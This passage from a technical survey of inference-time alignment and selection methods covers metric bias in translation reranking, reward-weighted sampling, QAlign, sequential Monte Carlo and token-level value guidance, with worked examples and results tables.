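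LLM judges don't have to be large or proprietary. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in one pass. These models ranked systems more accurately than traditional neural metrics. The corresponding 2026 WMT report, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

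Selection also has less to correct as first drafts improve. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) call for an end to easy test sets. Cohere describes the widely used WMT24++ test set as mostly solved by the best systems.

### Metric bias

A system that selects translations with a metric will score well on that metric, whether or not the translations are better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding. Human ratings decided the official ranking. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the 2026 human evaluation.

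Many researchers tried to avoid the problem by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested whether this works. The researchers drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro in 14 language pairs and selected among them with many metrics. The table shows some of the average scores. MetricX estimates errors, so lower is better, and chrF measures overlap in short sequences of letters.

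| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy search) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Translations scored highest on the metric used to select them, and their scores on related metrics also rose. Selecting with MetricX, for example, raised XCOMET-XXL by 3.2 points. But when professional translators marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, MBR decoding or reranking with a single metric was no better than greedy search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selecting with a single metric favoured fluent but inaccurate translations. Learned metrics can share this weakness because they often train on the same human ratings and start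 from similar language models, so a higher score on a second metric may not be independent confirmation.

The result differs from BLEURT's success in 2021, probably in part because Gemini's greedy translations left less room for improvement than beam search with a small model did. The older study also compared fewer languages.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference. They found that it distorts scores for individual translations even on metrics not used in the selection, and that it also arises when developers use a metric to filter training data. Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, ranked systems and translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs of the 2024 WMT evaluation. It helps evaluate a biased system but doesn't improve its translations.

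An ensemble of metrics can improve the selection itself. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by every metric and returned the one with the best average rank. Suppose that three metrics rank one candidate 1st, 40th and 52nd and another 6th, 4th and 8th. The first metric alone would select the first candidate, but the ensemble selects the second, whose average rank is 6 rather than 31. In the human evaluation, translations selected by an ensemble of metrics that permit commercial use had the fewest errors overall and were significantly better than those from greedy search. That ensemble included both simple overlap metrics and learned metrics, and the two kinds have different faults.

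Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example of how selection can go wrong even with a simple metric. To translate "postpone" into German, MBR decoding with chrF chose a sentence with the rare word "postponieren" over one with the ordinary "verschieben". This choice raised the chrF score but lowered the COMET and BLEURT scores. The researchers found the same tendency with all five metrics they used for selection and with several variants of MBR decoding.

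To address this, they clean up the table of pairwise similarities before averaging it. They split the table into components with singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, and keep only the largest. These should capture simple patterns across the table, such as agreement among the candidates, and leave out erratic scores for particular pairs. With learned metrics, this improved scores on metrics not used for the selection, but it worked less well with overlap metrics. But if a metric overrates a candidate in every comparison, that error also forms a simple pattern, so the cleaning would probably leave it in place.

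Metrics can carry social biases into translations too. *When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) cites evidence that QE models have gender biases, and that using these models to select translations systematically favours some gendered forms over others.

### How many candidates a sentence needs

Most systems generate the same number of candidates for every sentence. To test whether this makes sense, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to generate 1,024 translations for each of 960 English sentences, into Spanish, Russian and German. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from the 1,024 to estimate how the quality of the selected translation changes with the number of candidates.

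They then found the smallest number of candidates that gave each sentence 95% of its total gain. For example, if a sentence scores 0.70 with one candidate and 0.80 with 1,024, the total gain is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.795. For a 2-billion-parameter translation model, about 60% of sentences reached their threshold by 128 candidates, and the others kept improving. Stopping at 128 reduces the comparisons in MBR decoding from about a million to 16,384.

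Sentences tended to gain more from MBR decoding when the translation model was uncertain about its next tokens, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.69 across the four models. Uncertainty was a weaker predictor of how many candidates a sentence needed, with correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23. Once a system has generated some candidates, their diversity is a better guide to whether it needs more. If they still differ in meaning, additional candidates are likely to help.

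The study used COMET-22 both to guide MBR decoding and to measure the gains, so some of the improvement from more candidates may reflect metric bias. This is less of a concern for the reranking results, because the study selected outputs with CometKiwi and evaluated them with COMET-22, though the two metrics are closely related. Uncertainty and diversity predicted gains from reranking less well than gains from MBR decoding.

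QUIT, the method of Chen and colleagues, decides when to stop while the system is generating. It works as follows:

1. Generate eight candidates and record the best selection score so far.
2. Repeat until there are w recorded scores, where w is a fixed number.
3. If the highest and lowest of these scores differ by at most 0.001, stop and return the best candidate.
4. Otherwise, discard the recorded scores and continue, up to 512 candidates.

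Suppose that w = 4 and the best scores after 8, 16, 24 and 32 candidates are 0.841, 0.846, 0.852 and 0.852. The lowest and highest differ by 0.011, so the system continues. If the next four best scores are 0.8521, 0.8524, 0.8527 and 0.8527, the difference is 0.0006, and the system stops at 64 candidates.

Chen and colleagues tested QUIT with three models on 19 language pairs. With w = 8, it made the whole process 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for MBR decoding and 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast for reranking, and most automatic scores changed little. Two older methods that only reduce the number of comparisons in MBR decoding saved 5% or less, because generating the candidates took most of the time.

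Stopping early sometimes gave translations that scored lower on CometKiwi but better on other measures. Hy-MT2, a translation model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 0.837 on CometKiwi when it drew all 512 candidates for reranking, and 0.829 when QUIT stopped early with w = 4. But an LLM judge gave the translations from the full set a larger error penalty (2.37 against 2.03), and they overlapped less with human translations. This pattern, which looks like over-optimisation, also appeared in a second translation model but not in a general-purpose model.

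Further search can still help after the best score stops changing, because a much better candidate may turn up several batches later. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues gave every sentence eight candidates and then chose some sentences to receive 256. Choosing the sentences with the most diverse candidates worked better than choosing those whose best score was still changing.

### Reward models outside English

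Open-ended questions have no single correct answer, and most of the human comparisons used to train reward models are in English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-RewardBench* to test reward models in other languages, translating about 2,870 comparisons into 23 languages. The comparisons covered chat, safety and reasoning, and a separate test covered translation. Reward models were clearly less accurate outside English, especially in languages with less training data, and a model's preference between the same two responses could change with the language. Accuracy was higher when the translations were better, so part of the drop came from the translations themselves. Even a modest drop matters when a reward model is used for selection, because the best response has to outscore every other candidate.

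Later tests show the problem persists. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* covers 30 languages and includes open-ended writing and the use of language models as judges. Results varied substantially between languages, and human ratings showed the limits of automatic evaluation.

Metrics can also score languages on different scales. *XQ-MEval* (2026) constructed translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that nine common metrics gave different scores to equally good translations in different languages. A constant difference between languages doesn't affect the choice among answers in the same language, but it matters when a system uses one fixed threshold for every language. *XQ-MEval* proposes adjusting the scores so that their distributions match across languages.

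### Gains from a few samples

Selecting from a few samples can help in many languages, despite weaker reward models. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *When Life Gives You Samples*, using translated versions of difficult chatbot prompts. With five samples per prompt, their methods raised the win rate of Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from Cohere, by 9.0 percentage points over single samples. Models with 8 billion parameters gained 6.8 points on average in comparisons with proprietary models such as Gemini. An LLM judged these comparisons, so some of the gain may reflect preferences the judge shares with the selector.

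Methods that worked in English often failed in other languages. High temperatures give more varied samples but can make the text worse in languages that a model knows less well. Khairi and colleagues therefore included one greedy answer among the samples as a safe option. To choose among the five answers, they had a language model write a checklist for the prompt and judge all of them against it in a single pass. They also tried a version of MBR decoding that adds answers in a second language to the comparison, so that a model can use its stronger knowledge of English, for example, to choose an answer in another language.

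### Merging candidates

Choosing one candidate translation means keeping its errors. If one candidate gets the verb right and the noun wrong, and another does the reverse, both contain an error. *Don't Rank, Combine!* (Vernikos and Popescu-Belis, 2024) introduces QE-fusion, which merges candidates instead. The method starts from the candidate with the highest QE score and finds where the others differ from it. It then substitutes the alternative wordings, scores the resulting sentences and keeps the best. More than half of its outputs were translations that did not appear among the samples. QE-fusion scored higher on COMET and BLEURT than reranking or MBR decoding in five language pairs, but it chose wordings with a related metric, CometKiwi, so metric bias could explain part of the difference.

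Longer answers are harder to merge phrase by phrase. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (2025), Khairi and colleagues had a language model read all the candidates and write a new answer from their best parts. This consistently did better than best-of-n in tests in 11 languages and on three kinds of task. Some of the gain may come from the merging model's own knowledge rather than from the candidates.

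Best-of-n selection returns only texts that the reference model generated, whereas merging can produce a text that the model would almost never generate, and a feedback model is less reliable on such texts. Merging with a QE model also involves many small choices in favour of a higher score, so errors in that score have more opportunities to accumulate.

### Metrics for languages with little data

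For many languages, the first obstacle is that hardly any ratings exist. AfriCOMET, a version of COMET for African languages, therefore learns from ratings in well-resourced languages and starts from a language model trained on much more African text. Its developers collected ratings in 13 African languages to test it. IndicCOMET instead learned from about 7,000 new annotations in five Indian languages.

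Kovacs and colleagues included both metrics in their human evaluation, which covered translation from English into Hausa, Swahili, Malayalam and Hindi. On average across these and two better-resourced language pairs, the ensemble was more reliable than any single metric. Overlap metrics such as chrF can be used in an ensemble for any written language because they need no ratings.

A better metric can't make up for a weak translation model. MBR decoding relies on most candidates being roughly right, and it made translations worse when Freitag and colleagues used their smaller English–German model. The same failure is likely in languages that a model translates poorly, where the candidates may share the same wrong meaning. Reranking doesn't depend on agreement between candidates, but it needs a QE model that can identify good translations in a language where it was trained on few ratings.

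## Sampling in proportion to the score

As n grows, best-of-n keeps moving towards the highest-scoring response. Other methods fix the strength of selection in advance. They try to sample from the tilted distribution, which reweights the reference model's responses by exp(r/β), and use more computation only to approximate it more closely.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, worked out which tilted distribution best-of-n resembles at each n. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the matching β is approximately

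β = σ / ( a − (log log n + log 4π) / (2a) ), where a = √(2 · log n)

With σ = 1, β falls from 0.62 at n = 16 to 0.32 at n = 1,024, which makes selection stronger. A sampler with β fixed at 0.62 would have the same target after 1,024 samples as after 16.

### Weighted samples and weighted votes

The simplest way to approximate the tilted distribution is importance weighting. The system draws n responses from the reference model and gives response i the weight

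exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

Soft best-of-n with λ = 1/β returns one response at random according to these weights, and the distribution of its output approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

For questions with a definite answer, the system can use weighted voting instead. It adds up the weights of all responses that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose that six responses to a mathematics problem give three different answers, and β = 1:

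| Answer | Rewards of the responses that gave it | Votes | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 23% |
| 15 | 1, 1 | 2 | 42% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1 | 35% |

Majority voting returns 12, best-of-n returns 20, and weighted voting returns 15. For open-ended text, MBR decoding can apply the weights when it averages similarities.

Like best-of-n, weighting fails if the reference model rarely produces good responses, because the samples may not contain any. If a good response does appear, it can dominate the rest. For example, if 999 samples have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of 10, that one carries 96% of the weight at β = 1. Statisticians measure how concentrated the weight is with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 1.1, even though there are 1,000 samples.

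Drawing many samples from a large model also takes a lot of compute. The method in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (2025) draws the samples from a small model instead and corrects each reward for the difference between the two models' probabilities. This works only if the small model can also produce the good responses.

### Revising one response many times

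Instead of drawing every response from scratch, a system can keep one response and revise it repeatedly. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *QUEST*, introduced such a method for translation, based on a standard statistical procedure called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. QAlign, the method of Faria and Smith, applies it to general responses:

1. Generate a first response and score it with the reward model.
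2. Pick a position in the current response at random and delete everything from there on.
3. Let the reference model write a new ending, and score the result.
4. Accept the new response with the probability below. Otherwise, keep the old one.
5. Repeat from step 2, recording the current response each time.

The acceptance probability is

min( 1, exp( (r_new − r_old) / β ) · len_old / len_new )

where len is the length in tokens. If both responses are equally long, a higher reward always leads to acceptance. If the new reward is lower by 0.5 and β = 1, the probability is exp(−0.5), or 61%. A new response whose reward is higher by 0.5 but which is twice as long has a probability of 82%.

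Accepting some worse responses keeps the proportions right. In the three-response example from the first section, the tilted distribution at β = 1 gives A 29% of the time and C 42% of the time. Suppose every step rewrites the whole response. From A, the reference model proposes C 5% of the time, and the system always accepts it. From C, the reference model proposes A 70% of the time, but the system accepts only 5% of these proposals because A's reward is 3 lower than C's. Moves from A to C and from C to A each make up 1.5% of all steps, so they leave the proportions unchanged.

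### Why the rule needs no token probabilities

The general Metropolis–Hastings rule multiplies two ratios. The first compares how probable the two responses are under the target. Both share the text before the cut, so for the tilted distribution this ratio is

exp( (r_new − r_old) / β ) · P(new ending) / P(old ending)

where P is the reference model's probability of an ending given the shared beginning. The second ratio compares the chance of proposing the reverse change with the chance of proposing this one. To propose the new response, the system had to pick this cut, with probability 1/len_old, and then generate the new ending. To go back, it would have to pick the same cut in the new response, with probability 1/len_new, and generate the old ending. The second ratio is therefore

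( len_old / len_new ) · P(old ending) / P(new ending)

Multiplying the two ratios cancels the probabilities of the endings, leaving only the rewards and the lengths. Without the length ratio, the system would favour longer responses in proportion to their length.

QAlign can therefore work with a model whose weights and token probabilities are hidden, as long as users can have it continue a partial response. The cancellation works only if the model that generates the endings is also the one in the target. QUEST's default target weights translations by exp(r/β) alone, without the reference model, so QUEST does need the token probabilities. In a small comparison by Faria and colleagues, the two targets gave translations of similar quality.

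### Tests on translation

Faria and colleagues ran QUEST for 128 steps with two 7-billion-parameter models, translating between English and German and between English and Russian. They used CometKiwi-XL, a quality estimation model, for the rewards and XCOMET-XL to evaluate the results. QUEST gave a better combination of quality and variety than ordinary sampling in six of the eight settings. From German to English, ordinary sampling scored higher on XCOMET-XL, although QUEST raised the CometKiwi-XL score in every setting. This looks like the metric bias described in the previous section, and Faria and colleagues did not check the gains with human evaluation.

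QUEST did worse on long texts. The score it optimised still rose at every length, so Faria and colleagues suspect the main cause is that CometKiwi-XL was trained on short texts.

### QAlign against voting, best-of-n and DPO

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on school mathematics, using Llama 3.1 8B and a reward model trained to tell Llama's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. On GSM8K, best-of-n had the lower error rate at first, but its error rate began to rise as the number of samples grew towards 4,096, while QAlign's kept falling. They then used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model was less reliable on these problems, and plain majority voting beat both best-of-n and weighted voting. QAlign matched majority voting once it had enough computation.

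The second test compared QAlign with training on preferences. The openly documented Tülu 3 family includes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on example responses, a version trained further with DPO on 271,000 preference pairs, and a reward model trained on the same preference data. QAlign used the first model and the reward model, with β = 0.5. The table shows accuracy with 1,024 samples per question. MMLU-Redux has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and IFEval tests whether a response follows detailed instructions. IFEval responses can't be counted as votes, so MBR decoding replaced voting on that benchmark.

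| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | QAlign | DPO model, majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

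QAlign clearly beat the other methods that used the same model. Its lead over the DPO model is less clear, because the DPO model was slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks and most of QAlign's advantage in the average comes from TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, QAlign averages 70.9 and the DPO model 70.7.

QAlign generates about half as many tokens as 1,024 independent samples, because each revision keeps half of the response on average. When Faria and Smith compared the methods at equal computation during generation, the DPO model was better at small budgets but stopped improving sooner, and QAlign ended slightly ahead. This comparison leaves out the computation used for DPO training, and it measures accuracy, although DPO is usually used to produce responses that people prefer.

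### Copying and dropping partial texts

QAlign scores only finished responses. Sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, selects among several unfinished ones:

1. Extend each of N partial texts by a sentence or a block of tokens.
2. Give each a weight based on how promising it looks.
3. Draw N texts from this set at random, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.
4. Repeat until the texts are finished.

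The third step copies strong texts and drops weak ones. If four partial texts have weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, they receive 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 copies on average. The weakest text sometimes survives, whereas beam search would always drop it.

To target the tilted distribution, the system needs an estimate V of the average exp(r/β) that a partial text will have once finished. Each weight is the new estimate divided by the previous one. Suppose a text starts with V = 1, has estimates of 2 after the first block and 5 after the second, and finishes with exp(r/β) = 4. Its weights multiply to (2/1) · (5/2) · (4/5) = 4, so the overestimate of 5 cancels out. But the system may already have dropped better texts in favour of this one. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) proposed training a model to make these estimates.

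*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that with exact estimates, a system could sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, and computation would grow only in proportion to the length. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that without guidance on partial texts, computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps T. Sequential Monte Carlo avoids exponential growth if the error at each step is at most about 1/T. Small errors matter because they compound over many steps. Over 100 steps, an error of 1% per step multiplies to a factor of 2.7, and an error of 10% to a factor of nearly 14,000.

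Most experiments use mathematics, where reward models that score individual reasoning steps are available. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) gave several methods a budget of 64 generations per problem. The table shows their accuracy on MATH500.

| Model | One answer | Best-of-n | Parallel beam search | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
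| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Their version weights each partial solution by its current score without dividing by its previous score. It therefore favours solutions that score well at every step, so its target differs somewhat from the tilted distribution.

Reward models often score early steps more confidently than those steps justify. Copies of a few partial solutions then fill the whole set before it is clear whether they are right. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counters this by making the weights more equal whenever the effective sample size is low, mainly in the first half of the solution. On 128 problems from MATH500, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 60.2% to 66.4%, but a 7-billion-parameter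 model solved only one more problem.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at LinkedIn, combines sequential Monte Carlo with revision. The system keeps 16 partial solutions. When it copies a low-scoring one, it tries to replace the copy's latest block, and it writes short trial continuations to judge whether the replacement is better. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH500 from 71.0% for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo to 79.0%, compared with 74.0% for a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it raised accuracy from 78.7% to 87.8%. The HumanEval reward came from running unit tests, so that result is weak evidence of how the method would work with predictions of human judgement.

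### Slow exploration and waiting time

Methods that revise a response can take a long time to reach their target distribution. If the model chooses a proof strategy at token 10 of 1,000, cutting the text at a random point and regenerating the rest lets it reconsider that choice in only 1% of steps. Even then, the system may reject the new version. Faria and colleagues found that the revisions QUEST accepted were mostly near the end of the sentence, particularly when β was small.

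Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, cut more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, since such points tend to mark real decisions. To keep the target the same, they replace the length ratio in the acceptance rule with a ratio of cut probabilities. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 67.4% with random cuts to 71.9%. Their target used no reward model and favoured responses to which the language model assigned high probability. Unlike QAlign, the method needs token probabilities.

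Revisions must also happen one after another. If a full response takes ten seconds to generate, 1,024 QAlign steps take about 85 minutes, while 1,024 independent samples could all finish in ten seconds with enough hardware. QUEST took about six hours to process 2,000 texts on one graphics processor, versus one hour for ordinary sampling. Running several shorter chains of revisions in parallel reduces the wait, but each chain needs time to move away from its starting point. Sequential Monte Carlo can extend its partial texts in parallel, but must pause to compare them after each block.

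### Errors in the target

A fixed target limits over-optimisation but still contains the reward model's errors. The earlier reward model scores 999 out of 1,000 responses correctly and overrates the remaining one, which is nonsense. If the correct scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the nonsense scores 5, the tilted distribution returns nonsense 8% of the time at β = 1 and 75% of the time at β = 0.5. More computation only brings the system closer to these percentages. A final vote would remove the nonsense at β = 1 but not at β = 0.5.

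Choosing β therefore raises the same problem as choosing n. Faria and Smith set β so that QAlign accepted about half of its revisions on 128 training problems. This acceptance rate keeps the responses changing, but it doesn't measure how far the reward model can be trusted.

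## Scoring unfinished text to choose the next words

Best-of-n and QAlign score only finished responses, but feedback on unfinished text can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a response involves twenty choices between two equally likely words, and people want one particular word each time. The reference model makes all twenty choices correctly in about one in a million responses. A system that could check each word as it was generated would need about two attempts per word, or forty in all.

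A model that predicts, from the text so far, the reward that the finished text will get is called a value function.

### The rule for the next token

Write y for the text so far, z for a possible next token and V(x,y,z) for the value of the text with z added. The usual rule for choosing z is

π(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) · exp( λ · V(x,y,z) )

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive it by looking for the next-token distribution π that maximises

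λ · E[V(x,y,z)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where both terms concern only the next token. This is the RLHF objective with tokens in place of responses, V in place of the reward and λ in place of 1/β, so the algebra from the first section gives a tilted distribution over tokens. Its total runs over the vocabulary instead of over all possible responses, so a computer can calculate it.

Suppose that someone has described a terrible week and that the reply so far is "That sounds". With λ = 1, one step might look like this:

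| Next token | Reference probability | Value | Probability × exp(value) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| hard | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| exhausting | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

At λ = 5, "exhausting" would have a probability of 98%, and the reference model's preferences would hardly matter.

### Average reward and soft value

Mudgal and colleagues define V as the average reward that the text would get if the reference model wrote the rest. With this definition, the rule is optimal for each token taken separately, but the finished responses don't follow the tilted distribution that RLHF aims at. For that, V has to be the soft value:

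V_soft = (1/λ) · log E[ exp(λ·r) ]

where the average is again over the ways the reference model might finish the text.

To see why, write W for the average of exp(λ·r), the same quantity that sequential Monte Carlo estimates for its partial texts. With the soft value, the rule multiplies each token's reference probability by W(x,y,z). These products add up to W(x,y), because averaging over the next token and then over everything after it gives the average over all continuations. (This relation is a form of the soft Bellman equation, from which *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) derives the scores for a tree search.) The probability of z is therefore

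π_ref(z | x, y) · W(x,y,z) / W(x,y)

Multiplying these probabilities over all the tokens of a response gives π_ref(y|x) · exp(λ·r(x,y)) / W(x), because the W in each numerator cancels the W in the next token's denominator. W(x), the average before the first token, equals Z(x), so the product is exactly the tilted distribution.

The two values differ when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one word leads to a sure reward of 1 and another to an even chance of 0 or 2, so the average reward is 1 for both. At λ = 1, the soft values are 1 and log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43. If the reference model gives each word a probability of 50%, the average-reward rule keeps both at 50%, while the tilted distribution raises the riskier word to 61%. The riskier word has a higher soft value because guidance continues after it and leads to the reward of 2 in 88% of cases. The average-reward value is calculated as if the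 rest of the text will be unguided.

In this example, the mistake lowers the average reward minus the KL penalty only from 1.24 to 1.22. The gap grows with λ and with the spread of possible rewards. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the soft value exceeds the average by λ/2 times their variance. According to *Q♯* (2025), guiding by the average can give both a lower reward and a larger divergence from the reference model. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF.

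### Training the value function

People rate finished texts, so a value function has to learn about beginnings from ratings of whole texts. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, start from texts with a yes-or-no label, such as formal or informal. They turn each text into many training examples, one for every beginning, and give each beginning the label of the finished text. A classifier trained on these examples predicts whether a text will turn out formal, even if nothing in it is formal yet. Bayes' rule then gives the next token:

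P(z | text, formal) ∝ P(z | text) · P(formal | text, z)

A perfect classifier would sample exactly from the formal texts that the reference model can write.

The classifier can help the system choose words that set up later ones. In one test, the system had to complete a rhyming couplet whose second line had ten syllables in a fixed rhythm. To rhyme with "fear", it put "pretty" before "clear" so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable rather than too early. The system met all the rules for 44% of 154 first lines from Shakespeare's sonnets. A version of the language model fine-tuned for the task did so for 21%, and the original model for none.

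Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), use human ratings between 0 and 1 instead of labels. If s is the rating of a text with l tokens and r_t is the prediction after t tokens, the loss is

Σ_t t · (r_t − s)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

For a text of four tokens, the four predictions have weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so errors count less near the start, where the outcome is hardest to foresee. The reward model also reads only from left to right, so the system can store its calculations for the text so far and process only the new token for each candidate. With 20 candidates at each of 100 steps, this reduces the number of tokens processed from 101,000 to 2,000.

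Training with squared error pushes a prediction towards the average rating of the training texts that begin the same way. RAD's model for avoiding toxic text was trained on two million online comments, which may continue quite differently from text written by the language model being guided. Mudgal and colleagues instead train on the reference model's own responses, scored by a reward model. This pushes predictions towards the average reward of that model's continuations, although the reward of any single response is a noisy estimate of that average.

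They call this variant CD-FUDGE. A second variant, CD-Q, reduces the noise by learning from its own predictions one token ahead. Its target for an unfinished text is the average of the predictions for each possible next token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. In the table above, the target for "That sounds" would be 0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.5. The target is the actual reward only at the end of a response. CD-Q can learn from responses written by any model, but training requires the reference model's probabilities at every step.

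Both variants lost some of the reward model's accuracy. On pairs of finished responses, the reward model matched people's choices 70.9% of the time, compared with 62.9% for CD-FUDGE and 63.1% for CD-Q. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data caused the drop.

Guidance also produces text that differs from the value function's training data. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) describes how a value function trained only on the reference model's responses gives inaccurate scores to the better texts that guidance produces. The remedy is to generate new responses with guidance, retrain the value function on them and repeat.

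A developer who wants the soft value can use exp(λ·r) as the training target instead of r, but a few high-reward responses can then dominate the loss. At λ = 2, a response with a reward of 5 has a target of about 22,000, while one with a reward of 0 has a target of 1.

### Reward models applied to fragments

Training a value function takes extra work, so some systems simply apply an ordinary reward model to the unfinished text. ARGS, described by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, takes the ten most probable next tokens, adds each one to the text, and picks the token with the highest

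(language model's score) + w · r(x, text with the token added)

With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy search. This percentage is hard to interpret because the reward model was trained on comparisons, which don't fix the zero point of its scores, and because the same model both guided and evaluated the text. In a more independent evaluation on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one 64% of the time.

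Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on whole responses can give arbitrary scores to fragments, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of finished responses. If a three-token response has a reward of 2, its scores after each token could be 0, 0, 2 or 5, −4, 2, and the loss would be the same. The first set of scores gives no guidance until the last token, and the second strongly favours the first token for no good reason.

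The theorem concerns what the training data determine, but a real network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so its scores for fragments may still be informative. Rashid and colleagues checked this by truncating pairs of human-written summaries and asking two people which beginning looked more promising. The reward model agreed with them 50% of the time when a quarter of the text was visible, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% on full summaries. The figures are very rough, with only ten pairs at each length, but those for fragments are no better than guessing.

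Their repair is to train the reward model on fragments as well. If people preferred response y₊ to y₋, the loss for the first i tokens of each is

−log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y₊) − r(x, first i tokens of y₋) )

With enough data, the gap between the scores of two beginnings predicts how likely the first is to belong to the preferred response. Rashid and colleagues call the decoder that uses these scores PARGS. It doesn't sample from the tilted distribution either, because its scores lack the property that made the W terms cancel. Each next-token distribution is a ratio of two tilted distributions, one over texts of i tokens and one over texts of i − 1. These two distributions belong to different targets.

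The table shows average rewards from a reward model that scores whole responses and is separate from the one that guides PARGS. The language models were GPT-2 Large for summaries, Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Zephyr 7B for general instructions.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
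| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS did better than ARGS on all three tasks, though the difference in dialogue was within the margin of error. ARGS itself did better than ordinary sampling, so its scores for fragments must have been of some use. Best-of-10 was far ahead on dialogue and general instructions, and GPT-4 also preferred its responses there. The comparison with DPO is less informative, since DPO did worse than ordinary sampling on general instructions, which suggests the training went badly. In a human evaluation of 20 comparisons per method, PARGS beat ARGS in 45% and tied in 50%.

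### How small errors add up

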